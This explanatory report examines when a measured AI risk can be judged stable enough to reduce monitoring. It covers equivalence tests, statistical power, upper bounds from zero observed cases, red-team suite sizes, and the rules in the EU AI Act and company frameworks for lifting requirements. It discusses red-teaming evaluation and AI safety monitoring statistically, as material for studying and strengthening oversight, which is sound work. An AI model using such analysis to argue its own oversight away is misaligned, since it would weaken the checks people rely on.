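# Deciding when a measured AI risk is stable enough to stop monitoring it

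## What it means to say that an AI risk has stabilised

Companies that build AI systems and the authorities that regulate them track some risks with measurements, such as how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, how well a model scores on a test of laboratory skills, or how many crashes a driverless fleet has per million miles. This work takes money and attention, and eventually someone proposes doing less of it. In April 2025, for example, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, moved persuasion (the use of models to sway what people believe) out of the company's system for tracking severe dangers and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI cited no trend in any measurement of persuasion when it made this change.

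Some decisions to stop monitoring an AI risk rest on a trend, and judging them requires two definitions. A *measured risk* is a risk that someone tracks using a number that stands in for the harm itself, such as a harm rate, a test score or a crash rate. A *stability claim* is the claim that a measured risk is no longer changing by an amount that matters. Anyone who makes such a claim has to say which number they mean and how much change they would ignore.

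The choice of measure matters because a measure can stay flat for reasons unrelated to the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two records of self-driving car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced archive of incidents that reached the media, while California's records consist of collision reports that companies testing such cars must submit within ten days. The archive had no incidents in 54% of the months, but companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Someone who followed only the archive could have reported quiet periods during which companies were still reporting collisions to the state.

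In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call a trend flat when the difference between two periods stays within about 5% either way. Using the same band for every harm makes comparison easier, but it is hard to defend for any particular decision, since ignoring 5% more deaths is far more serious than ignoring 5% more rude answers. The probabilistic version of their scheme also labels flat trends "Unclassifiable", the same label it gives to cases where the data are too poor to tell. That may be harmless when the aim is to spot trouble, but a decision to stop monitoring requires telling the two apart, because a flat trend would support stopping and poor data should rule it out.

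A stable risk can still be high. Abraham and colleagues call one of the phases they define for AI harms "endemic and unmitigated". In this phase, incidents settle at a persistently high rate and countermeasures have made no real difference. They put deepfakes in this phase. The risk signal for deepfakes jumped in March 2022, then stayed high and nearly level for 43 months.

### Three things that can be flat

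A model's capabilities, the rate of harm in use, and the strength of the safeguards are separate quantities, measured in different ways. Developers test capabilities before release with exams and trial tasks. They look for harm in use through logs, complaints and incident reports. They check a safeguard by having testers try to get past it and counting how often the testers succeed.

One measure of an AI risk can stay flat while another changes. A model whose abilities have not changed for a year can do more damage in its second year because more people have learned what to use it for. Capability can also rise while the harm rate stays level because a filter catches the dangerous requests. In that case, the harm rate is evidence about the filter, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the filter failed.

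"How often harm occurs" can mean either the rate of harm or the total number of cases. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a month with a chatbot and 2 in every 10,000 go badly, which makes 2,000 bad conversations. If use doubles and the rate stays the same, there are 4,000, so twice as many people are harmed even though a chart of the rate is flat.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The number of conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number that went wrong in this way rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number rose by two thirds. A company and a regulator could each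 quote an accurate figure and disagree about whether things had improved.

These estimates are rough. They rest on OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's own scores for how its models respond. OpenAI measured those scores on "challenging" conversations, but Mengesha and colleagues apply them to all conversations with such signs and to other companies' chatbots, so the levels are probably too high. The trend is more reliable than the levels, provided the bias stayed constant.

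But the trend depends on whether the harm is totalled by year or by month. The same inputs put the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying them out month by month gives about 130,000 bad conversations in January 2024, roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. The yearly totals show only an increase, while the monthly totals show a sharp rise and then a return to the starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike and its reversal as a single steady change.

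### Four decisions and the grounds for them

Someone who accepts that a risk is stable can respond in several ways, and people often confuse them. The mildest response is to measure the risk less often or on a smaller sample. Measurement continues, so a new rise will still show up, but later.

Loosening a safeguard is different from stopping monitoring because it changes what is being measured. A flat record from the years when the safeguard was on doesn't establish that the harm would stay flat without it. If the safeguard kept the harm flat, the record is a reason to keep the safeguard.

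A developer can also move a risk to a lower category. The beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps biological and chemical capabilities as a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures at every deployment the framework covers and for which it prepares safeguards in advance. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a new tier of Research Categories, where it works to understand the threat and periodically reviews the findings. It put persuasion in neither tier, which is the fourth decision, to stop tracking. The blogger thezvi objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

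People give five reasons to stop monitoring an AI risk: the risk is stable, a fix has reduced it, it is out of scope, nobody can measure it properly, or measuring it costs too much. Only the first two are claims about the data. The other three may be good reasons to stop, but all three can be true while the risk is rising.

A claim that a risk is stable only requires evidence that its measured level has not changed by more than a stated amount. A claim that a fix lowered the risk also requires evidence that the fix caused the fall and is still in place. Mengesha and colleagues recommend continued monitoring even where harm per use is falling, because it could rise again if the controls fail.

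OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because of the framework's scope. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter, or deal with it through its other policies. The framework's test for adding a capability is similar. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. The criteria do not include whether the measurements have levelled off.

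The requirement that a risk be measurable means that a danger can get less scrutiny because it is hard to study. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to develop better measurements for its Research Categories. Mengesha and colleagues instead treat "we cannot estimate this" as a finding in its own right and a reason to collect more data.

A developer may also have practical reasons to cut monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that automatic monitors produce large volumes of alerts that staff have to check by hand, and that logging what users do raises privacy concerns. A developer who cuts monitoring for these reasons should say so, rather than claim that there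 is nothing left to find.

### Stopping too early and monitoring for nothing

A developer can get the decision wrong by ending monitoring while the risk is still rising or about to rise, or by continuing to pay for monitoring after the risk has stabilised.

A little arithmetic shows how the balance shifts with the stakes. Let *C* be the yearly cost of monitoring, *p* the probability that the risk is in fact rising, and *L* the extra harm that follows if nobody notices in time. Assuming that monitoring would catch the rise and that someone would act on it, monitoring is worth its price as long as

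*p* × *L* > *C*.

If monitoring costs $1 million and missing a rise in the risk would do $10 million of harm, monitoring is worthwhile only when the chance of a rise is above 10%. If the harm would be $1 billion, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk is stable should therefore stop monitoring in the first case and continue in the second.

*L* depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the exposure once they discover it. Abraham and colleagues contrast two cases. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its autonomous operations. It could do this because a few companies run identifiable fleets under government permits. The suspension could not undo the death, but it limited further harm. No regulator can recall deepfake software from anonymous users around the world, and people had copied the tools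 thousands of times before any authority took an interest. Stopping monitoring too early therefore exposes people to whatever harm the cars cause before the problem is discovered, but with deepfakes it also exposes them to much of the harm that comes afterwards.

Stopping too early is also harder to notice than monitoring for too long, because it ends the measurements that would have revealed the mistake. Needless monitoring appears in the budget every year, so someone will eventually question it. Abraham and colleagues say that false alarms still need to be weighed against missed ones for each audience that has to act on them.

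### The statistical vocabulary

Most stability claims come with a statistical test, and knowing four terms is enough to understand the results. The California driverless-car data illustrate the first three. Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly number of archived incidents per million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024. The line fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, and they describe the rate as declining.

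The *null hypothesis* is the statement that researchers assume is true until the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the true slope is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The p-value for this line was 0.274, so if the real rate were not changing, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, in about 27 of every 100 such records. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. This result is therefore *non-significant*, and the test does not support describing the rate as declining.

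Concluding from a large p-value that the rate was flat would be just as wrong. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and they may be equally usual under many other hypotheses. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It depends on all the assumptions used to compute it, so it loses its meaning if someone picked the starting month, or the analysis, after seeing which one gave the answer they wanted.

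A *confidence interval* is more informative because it gives the range of values that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. Calculated from the slope and its p-value, the interval here is roughly −0.06 to +0.02 incidents per million miles per month. The data are therefore compatible with a marked fall, no change, or a rise that would add almost one incident per million miles over the four years. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value, but there is no guarantee that any particular interval does.

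For a stability claim, the width of the interval matters more than whether it includes zero. Greenland and colleagues compare an interval from 5 to 40 with one from −5 to 10. The second is much more precise, even though it includes zero. Seeing the interval also changes how people read a result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) covers studies of Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw only the test, against 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

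*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is real. Suppose a developer checks 5,000 conversations each quarter, and the harm rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 between one quarter and the next. Reviewers should expect about 5 harmful conversations in the first quarter and 10 in the second. A standard comparison of the two quarters has at best about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. With 50,000 conversations a quarter, the power is above 95%. Cutting the sample to save money therefore makes a non-significant result more likely, whether or not the risk has changed.

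Researchers often plan for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a real change of the size they planned for. In monitoring, a false alarm leads to unnecessary watching, while a miss can lead to stopping too early. The usual settings thus make a miss four times as likely as a false alarm, even though a miss is the worse error when the harm is irreversible. An equivalence test, the subject of the next section, reverses the burden of proof by assuming at the start that there is a change big enough to matter.

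## Why a non-significant trend does not show stability, and which tests can

Suppose a developer samples chatbot conversations every month and records the share that end in a particular harm. After a year it has twelve rates, and a manager proposes checking less often because they show no significant trend. The figures in this example are invented.

The usual approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the monthly rates, because the slope of that line is roughly the percentage change per month. Suppose the slope is 0.020, a rise of about 2% a month or 27% a year. Its standard error, which measures how far monthly noise is likely to have pushed the estimate from the true slope, is 0.015. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives 1.33. For a line fitted to twelve points, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.21, so the manager is right that the trend is non-significant.

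The non-significant trend is little evidence that the rate is stable, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.013 to 0.053 a month. At the lower end the rate would fall by 15% in a year, and at the upper end it would almost double. The best single estimate is a rise of more than a quarter over the year.

Twelve months of such noisy data were unlikely to produce a significant result even if the harm rate was rising. If the true slope were 0.019, enough to double the rate in three years, the test would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Four times out of five, the manager would see a non-significant trend and could make the same proposal while the rate rose by 26% a year.

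### Putting the burden of proof on stability

Before running an equivalence test, the developer has to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest change it would treat as negligible. If it would ignore any trend slower than a doubling or halving in three years (36 months), the margin is ±ln(2)/36, or about ±0.019 a month on the natural-log scale.

The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One has the null hypothesis that the slope is −0.019 or lower, and the other that it is +0.019 or higher. The analyst can claim stability only after rejecting both. In the example, the calculations are:

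- against a fast fall: (0.020 + 0.019) / 0.015 = 2.6, with a p-value of about 0.01
- against a fast rise: (0.020 − 0.019) / 0.015 = 0.07, with a p-value of about 0.5

The data rule out a fall faster than the margin but are far from ruling out a rise faster than the margin, so the analyst has not shown stability.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* describes a quicker way to reach the same verdict, which is to calculate the 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves out 5% at one end. Here the interval runs from −0.007 to 0.047, well past the margin's upper limit of 0.019.

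Even a perfectly flat line would have failed, because the 90% interval extends 0.027 either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin. The developer could have calculated this beforehand from the noise in its data. It would need at least 15 months of data for a flat line to pass, and about 21 months for a roughly 80% chance of showing stability if the rate really is flat.

Ecologists face the same problem when they want to show that an animal population is stable. In *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, Dixon and Pechmann (2005) argued that the usual tests of trend are unsuitable for this, because failing to reject "no trend" does not prove it. They proposed two one-sided tests on the log-linear slope, with a margin of ±0.0346 a year, which corresponds to a population doubling or halving in 20 years, or a looser margin of ±0.0693, which corresponds to 10 years. When they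 applied the method to four amphibian populations, they found significant evidence of no trend in one. The usual test could not have distinguished such a population from one with too little data.

### What a second year of data changes

Now suppose the developer keeps measuring for another year, with the same noise, and the slope over all 24 months is again 0.020. The standard error falls by more than half, to about 0.005, because the precision of a slope depends on how long a period the measurements cover as well as on how many there are.

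| | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope per month | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Standard error | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| p-value against no trend | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.013 to 0.053 | 0.009 to 0.031 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.007 to 0.047 | 0.011 to 0.029 |
| Stability shown at ±0.019? | No | No |

The harm rate is now clearly rising, by somewhere between 11% and 45% a year. If it was rising this fast during the first year too, the manager's proposal would have cut monitoring while the rate was going up.

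The data don't settle whether the rise is fast enough to matter, because the interval includes slopes on both sides of 0.019. Dixon and Pechmann (2008), in a reply also called *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, describe a separate test for this. Camp and colleagues proposed it to detect "ecologically meaningful" trends, and its null hypothesis is that any trend is negligible. The 24-month data would not pass that test either, so the developer can say that the rate is rising but not that it's rising faster than the developer's own limit.

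A second year of data could also have supported the manager. With 24 months of data, any estimated slope between about −0.010 and +0.010 would have passed the equivalence test. If the true slope were zero, the chance of passing would have been over 90%.

### Treating the first flat stretch as stability

Drug researchers often need to know when repeated doses have brought a drug's concentration in the blood to a *steady state*, where it no longer builds up from one dose to the next. One method is to measure the concentration just before each dose, fit a line, and declare a steady state once the slope is not significantly different from zero. In one version, the analyst starts with all the samples and drops the earliest, one at a time, until the slope is no longer significant. *Noncompartmental evaluation of time to steady-state*, a guide to pharmacokinetic software, includes a stepwise test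 of this kind.

Schütz (2021), in *Achievement of Steady State*, advised against treating a non-significant slope as evidence of a steady state and used a simulation to show why. He took two series of drug concentrations with the same upward slope over the last three doses. In the series with little noise, the slope was significant, so someone using this method would conclude that the drug had not reached a steady state. In the noisier series, the slope was not significant, so poor measurement would lead them to declare a steady state although the drug was still building up.

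The European Medicines Agency considered a specific statistical method unnecessary in bioequivalence studies, which compare two versions of a drug, and accepted descriptive data. According to *Steady-state achievement*, a post on the same forum, members of the agency's pharmacokinetics working party confirmed in 2013 that they expected only each patient's concentrations and plots of them, not a test. That may be reasonable for a drug, because researchers know how quickly the body clears it and can predict when the concentration should level off. Nobody has a comparable theory of when the harm from a chatbot should level off, so a chart that looks flat is weaker evidence that it has.

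Dropping early data also makes a real trend harder to detect, because a shorter series gives the test less power. In the 24-month example, the rise is clear over the full period. But if the rate rises by 0.020 a month throughout, any given 12-month stretch has about a three-in-four chance of showing a non-significant trend. Someone who looks for a flat stretch in a rising series will usually find one. Checking as each month's data arrives and stopping at the first non-significant result is the same mistake. Sequential tests, which set a stricter standard at each check, are designed for repeated checking.

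### Tests that count only a rise

A developer considering less monitoring usually worries only about a rise in risk. A *non-inferiority test*, the one-sided form of the equivalence test, checks only whether the risk has risen by more than the margin. The name comes from drug trials meant to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The 12-month data also fail this test, because they do not rule out the fast rise.

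The two tests give different answers when a risk is falling. If the slope over 24 months had been −0.020, the harm rate would have passed the non-inferiority test but failed the equivalence test, because a rate that falls by a fifth each year is not stable. The non-inferiority test is normally enough for deciding whether to stop monitoring. But if the rate falls sharply and nobody can explain why, the measurement should be checked first, because a logging fault could produce the same fall.

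A non-inferiority test also needs a fixed baseline, which should be the rate originally judged acceptable. If each annual review compares the rate only with the previous year's and allows a 26% increase, the rate can double over three years and still pass every review.

### Where the margin comes from

The most defensible way to set a margin is to translate it into harm. If a chatbot has 2,000 bad conversations a month and usage stays steady, a 26% rise adds about 520 a month by the end of the year. Someone at the company has to be willing to state in writing that this increase is negligible. They might do so for rude answers, but would be very unlikely to for answers that encourage self-harm.

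Another way to set the margin comes from drug trials, where researchers commonly limit it to a fraction of the existing treatment's benefit over a placebo, so that a new drug can't pass if it loses most of that benefit. The same method works for AI safeguards. If a filter reduced a harm from 5 to 3 cases per 10,000 conversations, a margin that allowed the rate to return to 5 would let the filter's whole benefit disappear without being detected. The highest rate allowed would have to be well below 5, perhaps 4.

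Basing the margin on measurement noise is more doubtful. Schmelzer, Mischo and Innerbichler study medicines in storage, where precise measurements can make a tiny trend statistically significant. They use measures of variability, including that of the measuring method, to decide which trends matter in practice, which helps avoid needless alarms. For an AI harm, though, a margin based on noise alone would widen as the measurements got worse, making the test easiest to pass for the developer with the poorest data.

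A developer can choose the margin to get the answer it wants. For example, the 90% interval for the 12-month data ends at 0.047, so a margin of ±0.048 would turn the same data into a finding of stability, even though a risk growing at 0.048 a month doubles in just over 14 months.

Fixing the margin in writing before anyone sees the data prevents this trick. But the margin may still be too wide, and a company that knows how noisy its data are can work out in advance which margin it will pass. Publishing the confidence interval along with the verdict is better protection, because a regulator who thinks the margin is too wide can then apply a narrower one. Equivalence tests do have a real weakness, which is that they depend on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. But a decision to stop monitoring depends on that judgement whichever test is used, and a significance test leaves it unstated.

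### When a non-significant result carries some evidence

A non-significant result is some evidence of stability if the test had a good chance of detecting a change that matters. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the result would be if the risk were flat than if it were rising at the smallest rate that matters.

If a risk is flat, a trend test at the 5% level gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. In the 12-month example, a risk rising at 0.019 a month also gives one almost 80% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under stability as under that rise, which makes it weak evidence of stability. With 24 months of data, the test has about 93% power, so the same rise would give a non-significant result only about 7% of the time. That result would then be roughly 14 times as likely if the risk is flat as if it is rising.

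Even when a test has high power, the interval is a better guide than the power. Suppose the 24 months had produced a slope of 0.0105. This is non-significant, and the test had high power, but the 90% interval extends just beyond 0.019, so the result still doesn't show stability. An analyst who reported only the power and the p-value would have hidden that.

Some analysts calculate power after the test, treating the observed slope as the true one. For the 12-month data this gives about 23%. This figure only restates the p-value, because both are calculated from the same slope and standard error. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an "observed power" of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered, whether the risk is stable or the data are poor. A useful power calculation uses the margin instead of the observed slope,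 because the margin does not depend on the results.

### Other trend tests and what they miss

The *Mann-Kendall test* does not assume that the trend is a straight line. It compares every pair of months, 66 pairs in a year, and counts how often the later month is higher and how often it is lower, so a single extreme month has little effect on the result. But its null hypothesis is again that there is no trend, so a non-significant result still does not show stability. The test also detects only movement that goes mostly one way. In a series that spikes and then falls back, like the monthly estimates of bad chatbot conversations about suicide, the rises and falls can cancel out. Analysts often report the median of all the pairwise slopes alongside this test, and a confidence interval for that median can be compared with a margin as before.

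Economists use different tests to check whether a series is *stationary*, meaning that its average and the size of its fluctuations stay the same over time. The usual alternative is a random walk, in which each month's value is the previous month's plus a random step, so the series can drift away and never return. Two common tests start from opposite null hypotheses. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test assumes a random walk, so rejecting its null hypothesis supports stationarity. The KPSS test assumes stationarity, so rejecting its null hypothesis supports a random walk.

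Applying both tests is sensible because agreement between them is more convincing than either result alone. With a year or two of monthly data, however, neither test will probably reject its null hypothesis. An analyst who then reported only the KPSS result could say that the series "passed" a stationarity test, although the test had only failed to reject stationarity in a small sample.

A series can be stationary without being stable enough to stop monitoring. Both tests have versions that allow for a steady trend, and these can classify a harm rate that climbs by 27% a year as stationary around its trend line. A stationary series can also swing between very low and very high levels. One abrupt jump to a new level, which a new model might cause, can make an otherwise steady series look like a random walk in the Dickey-Fuller test. None of these tests includes a margin, so none can show that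 a change is too small to matter.

*Autocorrelation* affects nearly every test of a monthly series. Harm rates in neighbouring months tend to be similar because the same model, users and news stories are present in both. Ordinary formulas treat the months as independent, so they give intervals that are too narrow. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, the standard error in the 24-month example should be about 0.009 rather than 0.005, and the rise would be only just significant. An equivalence test that ignored the correlation would also use too narrow an interval and could declare stability too soon.

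The program that accompanies Dixon and Pechmann's paper, *SAS program code to estimate regression slopes and then test equivalence*, accounts for correlation between years by letting each year's error depend on the previous year's. It then runs the two one-sided tests on yearly counts of breeding females in two salamander species. The correction needs a reasonably long series, because twelve points are too few to estimate the correlation with any confidence.

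### A two-point margin in AI safety testing

Researchers have begun to use equivalence tests on AI systems. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied whether a model's safety scores hold up when it runs inside a *scaffold*, software that has the model work in several steps. He compared six models' direct answers with their answers in three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model reason in a loop and call simple tools, the multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model that criticises the answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts for separate calls. The study covered 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks. The same logic applies to comparing a risk in two periods, although this study compared configurations.

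Gringras fixed a margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data. He justified it as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and noted that it was smaller than the gaps between models on any of the benchmarks. With three scaffolds and four benchmarks there were twelve comparisons, and four of them met the standard for equivalence. The results include all four combinations of the two kinds of test:

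| Significant difference? | Within ±2 points? | What follows | Example from Gringras (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A real but negligible change | ReAct, all benchmarks together: −1.2 to −0.3 |
| Yes | No | A change that may matter | ReAct, refusing the right requests: −6.4 to −4.1 |
| No | Yes | Evidence of stability | ReAct, not flattering the user: −1.1 to +1.7 |
| No | No | Undecided | Map-reduce, not flattering the user: −1.5 to +2.1 |

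In the last row, the average difference was only 0.2 points, but the interval extends slightly beyond the margin. Someone looking only at the average and the p-value would call that result stable.

That average also hides large changes. On the same questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging across benchmarks hides changes too. The multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to direct answers when Gringras pooled all the results, but it lowered scores on a test of social bias by 7.6 points and raised them on a test of common misconceptions by 4.1. An equivalence test supports a claim only about the average it was run on. A developer that wants to stop monitoring a risk for every model and every group of users needs the test to pass for each of them, which takes far more data.

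Gringras also listed alternative margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. If we apply them to his intervals, one of the twelve comparisons passes at 1 point, four at 2, five at 3 and six at 5. The conclusion is fairly robust here, since most of the comparisons that fail would do so at any sensible margin. How much a 2-point loss matters also depends on the starting level. If a model is safe 98% of the time, losing 2 points doubles its failures, whereas at 70% the same loss raises them by only a fifteenth.

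Changing the questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, several times the margin. Scores from two years are therefore not comparable if the test or the grading method changed in between.

A flat result is also uninformative if the instrument could not have detected a change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computations. Eight models did no better than guessing, and an equivalence test put any advantage below 0.15 percentage points on the study's measure. To check that the procedure could detect this ability, Ferrara then ran it on a model trained to report such changes, which classified all 200 test cases correctly. A developer can easily add this kind of *positive control* to its monitoring by putting known harmful conversations into the sample each month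 and checking that its graders still catch them.

### What zero observed cases can show

For rare harms there may be no trend to fit, because every month's count is zero. The data still set an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

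*p* = 3 / *n*.

A developer that finds no harm in 500 conversations can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is below about 0.6%. A higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

Two clean quarters in a row do not show that the rate is stable. If the developer checks 500 conversations each quarter and finds nothing either time, the rate could still have risen fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%. The developer can defend a claim that the rate is still below some tolerable level, but it has to choose that level beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) takes this approach to checking how often its method for evaluating AI systems raises a false finding. It reports no false findings in 20 components of a simulated system, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate, against a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance. It explicitly declines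 to claim that the method has no false positives.

A sample size chosen on the assumption that no cases will appear can be too small if the harm is rare but real. To show that a rate is below 2 in 10,000, a developer needs about 15,000 conversations with no cases among them. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size will contain at least one case nearly four times out of five, and the developer will fail to show that the rate is below 2 in 10,000 even though it is. The developer needs a larger sample and a rule that allows for a few cases.

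Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what a result with no failures shows in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, succeeds, the upper limit on the model's failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing the whole set without a failure. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites she examined contains.

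Kaur doesn't dismiss such tests, because 299 prompts are enough to meet the same 5% standard for a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Showing that a rate has changed takes more prompts than putting a limit on it. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,700 prompts for each of the two versions compared. The eight suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect that fall. A non-significant difference between last year's model and this year's on one of these suites is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

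She also ties the amount of evidence needed to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be at some worrying level or at half that level. If the worrying level is 1 in 100, then 915 prompts with no harm are enough to justify release. If it is 1 in 1,000, the regulator needs about 9,200 such prompts, and if it is 1 in 10,000, about 92,000.

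These calculations assume that trials are independent, but in real test sets they rarely are. Testers write many prompts as variations on one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Monitoring samples have the same problem if many of the conversations come from the same few users.

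The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second suite with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. She points out that this shows only that the suites differ from ordinary use, since real attacks might look more like the test prompts. A random sample of actual conversations avoids much of the problem but will contain few determined attackers.

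Adding more prompts eventually becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that for a harm rarer than about 1 in 70,000, finding no cases in 100,000 independent prompts is less than twice as likely at half the rate as at the full rate. Testers learn far more from each attempt if they can provoke the harm reliably in a dangerous model but rarely in a safe one. In her illustration, a campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence when it fails as about 4,400 fixed prompts do for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. To know those percentages, testers have to try their methods on a model known to be dangerous.

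## Written rules for lifting a requirement in law, company frameworks and proposed treaties

A developer with good data on a risk can still lift a requirement without consulting the data, unless a rule obliges it to. A workable rule specifies who decides, what evidence they need, who has to prove their case and what happens afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, AI companies' published safety frameworks and proposed treaties to limit AI all contain rules for lifting requirements, but few of these rules specify all four.

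### Removing a use or a model from the EU's lists

The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and lists those uses in an annex. Under Article 7(3), as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can remove a use from the list if it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the removal.

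The first condition concerns the level of the risk, not its trend, so a use whose harms have been flat at a high level stays on the list. The second makes it harder to rely on a good record alone, because the duties the Commission would be lifting may be the reason the record is good. Both conditions put the burden of proof on whoever argues for removal, but the Act does not specify how much data would meet it.

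Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The effort has to be proportionate to the risk, so a company could argue for doing less as the risk falls, but the duty has no end date. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so if the Commission takes a use off the high-risk list, companies no longer have to gather the data that would best show whether the removal was a mistake. The Commission could put the use back, but it would have to learn of the problem from complaints, researchers or the press.

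Article 52(5) covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk. The developer must wait at least six months after the designation to request a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission may decline the request. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

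The burden of proof here falls on the developer. The Commission judges these models by criteria such as size, the computing power used in training, benchmark scores and number of users. These mostly describe what a model can do and how many people it reaches, so a low harm rate would not be the obvious evidence to offer. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model might lose its designation because newer ones are more capable, even if it is as dangerous as before.

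Developers of such models can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code reduces their duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, they do not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the assessed model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of dangerous capability. It must also have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk.

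This resembles a non-inferiority test, since only an increase in risk counts against the new model. But the Code does not give a number for "negligible", and a quick benchmark may be too coarse to detect an increase that matters. The comparison also does not measure changes outside the model, such as attackers learning to use it better.

### When a company may lower its own safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first switched on these protections in May 2025. They include filters at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", controls on who may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who report ways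 around them. Anthropic may change the details but has to keep the measures "equally or more robust".

Anthropic's promise sets the first filters as a fixed minimum, so the company can't weaken them little by little. But the plan for these weapons includes no test of robustness and no margin, so two filters could both count as "equally robust" even if one lets through twice as many dangerous answers. Anthropic makes the comparison itself and reports updates in its Risk Reports, which it aims to have outside experts review. The plan also gives no condition for ending the protections if the danger recedes.

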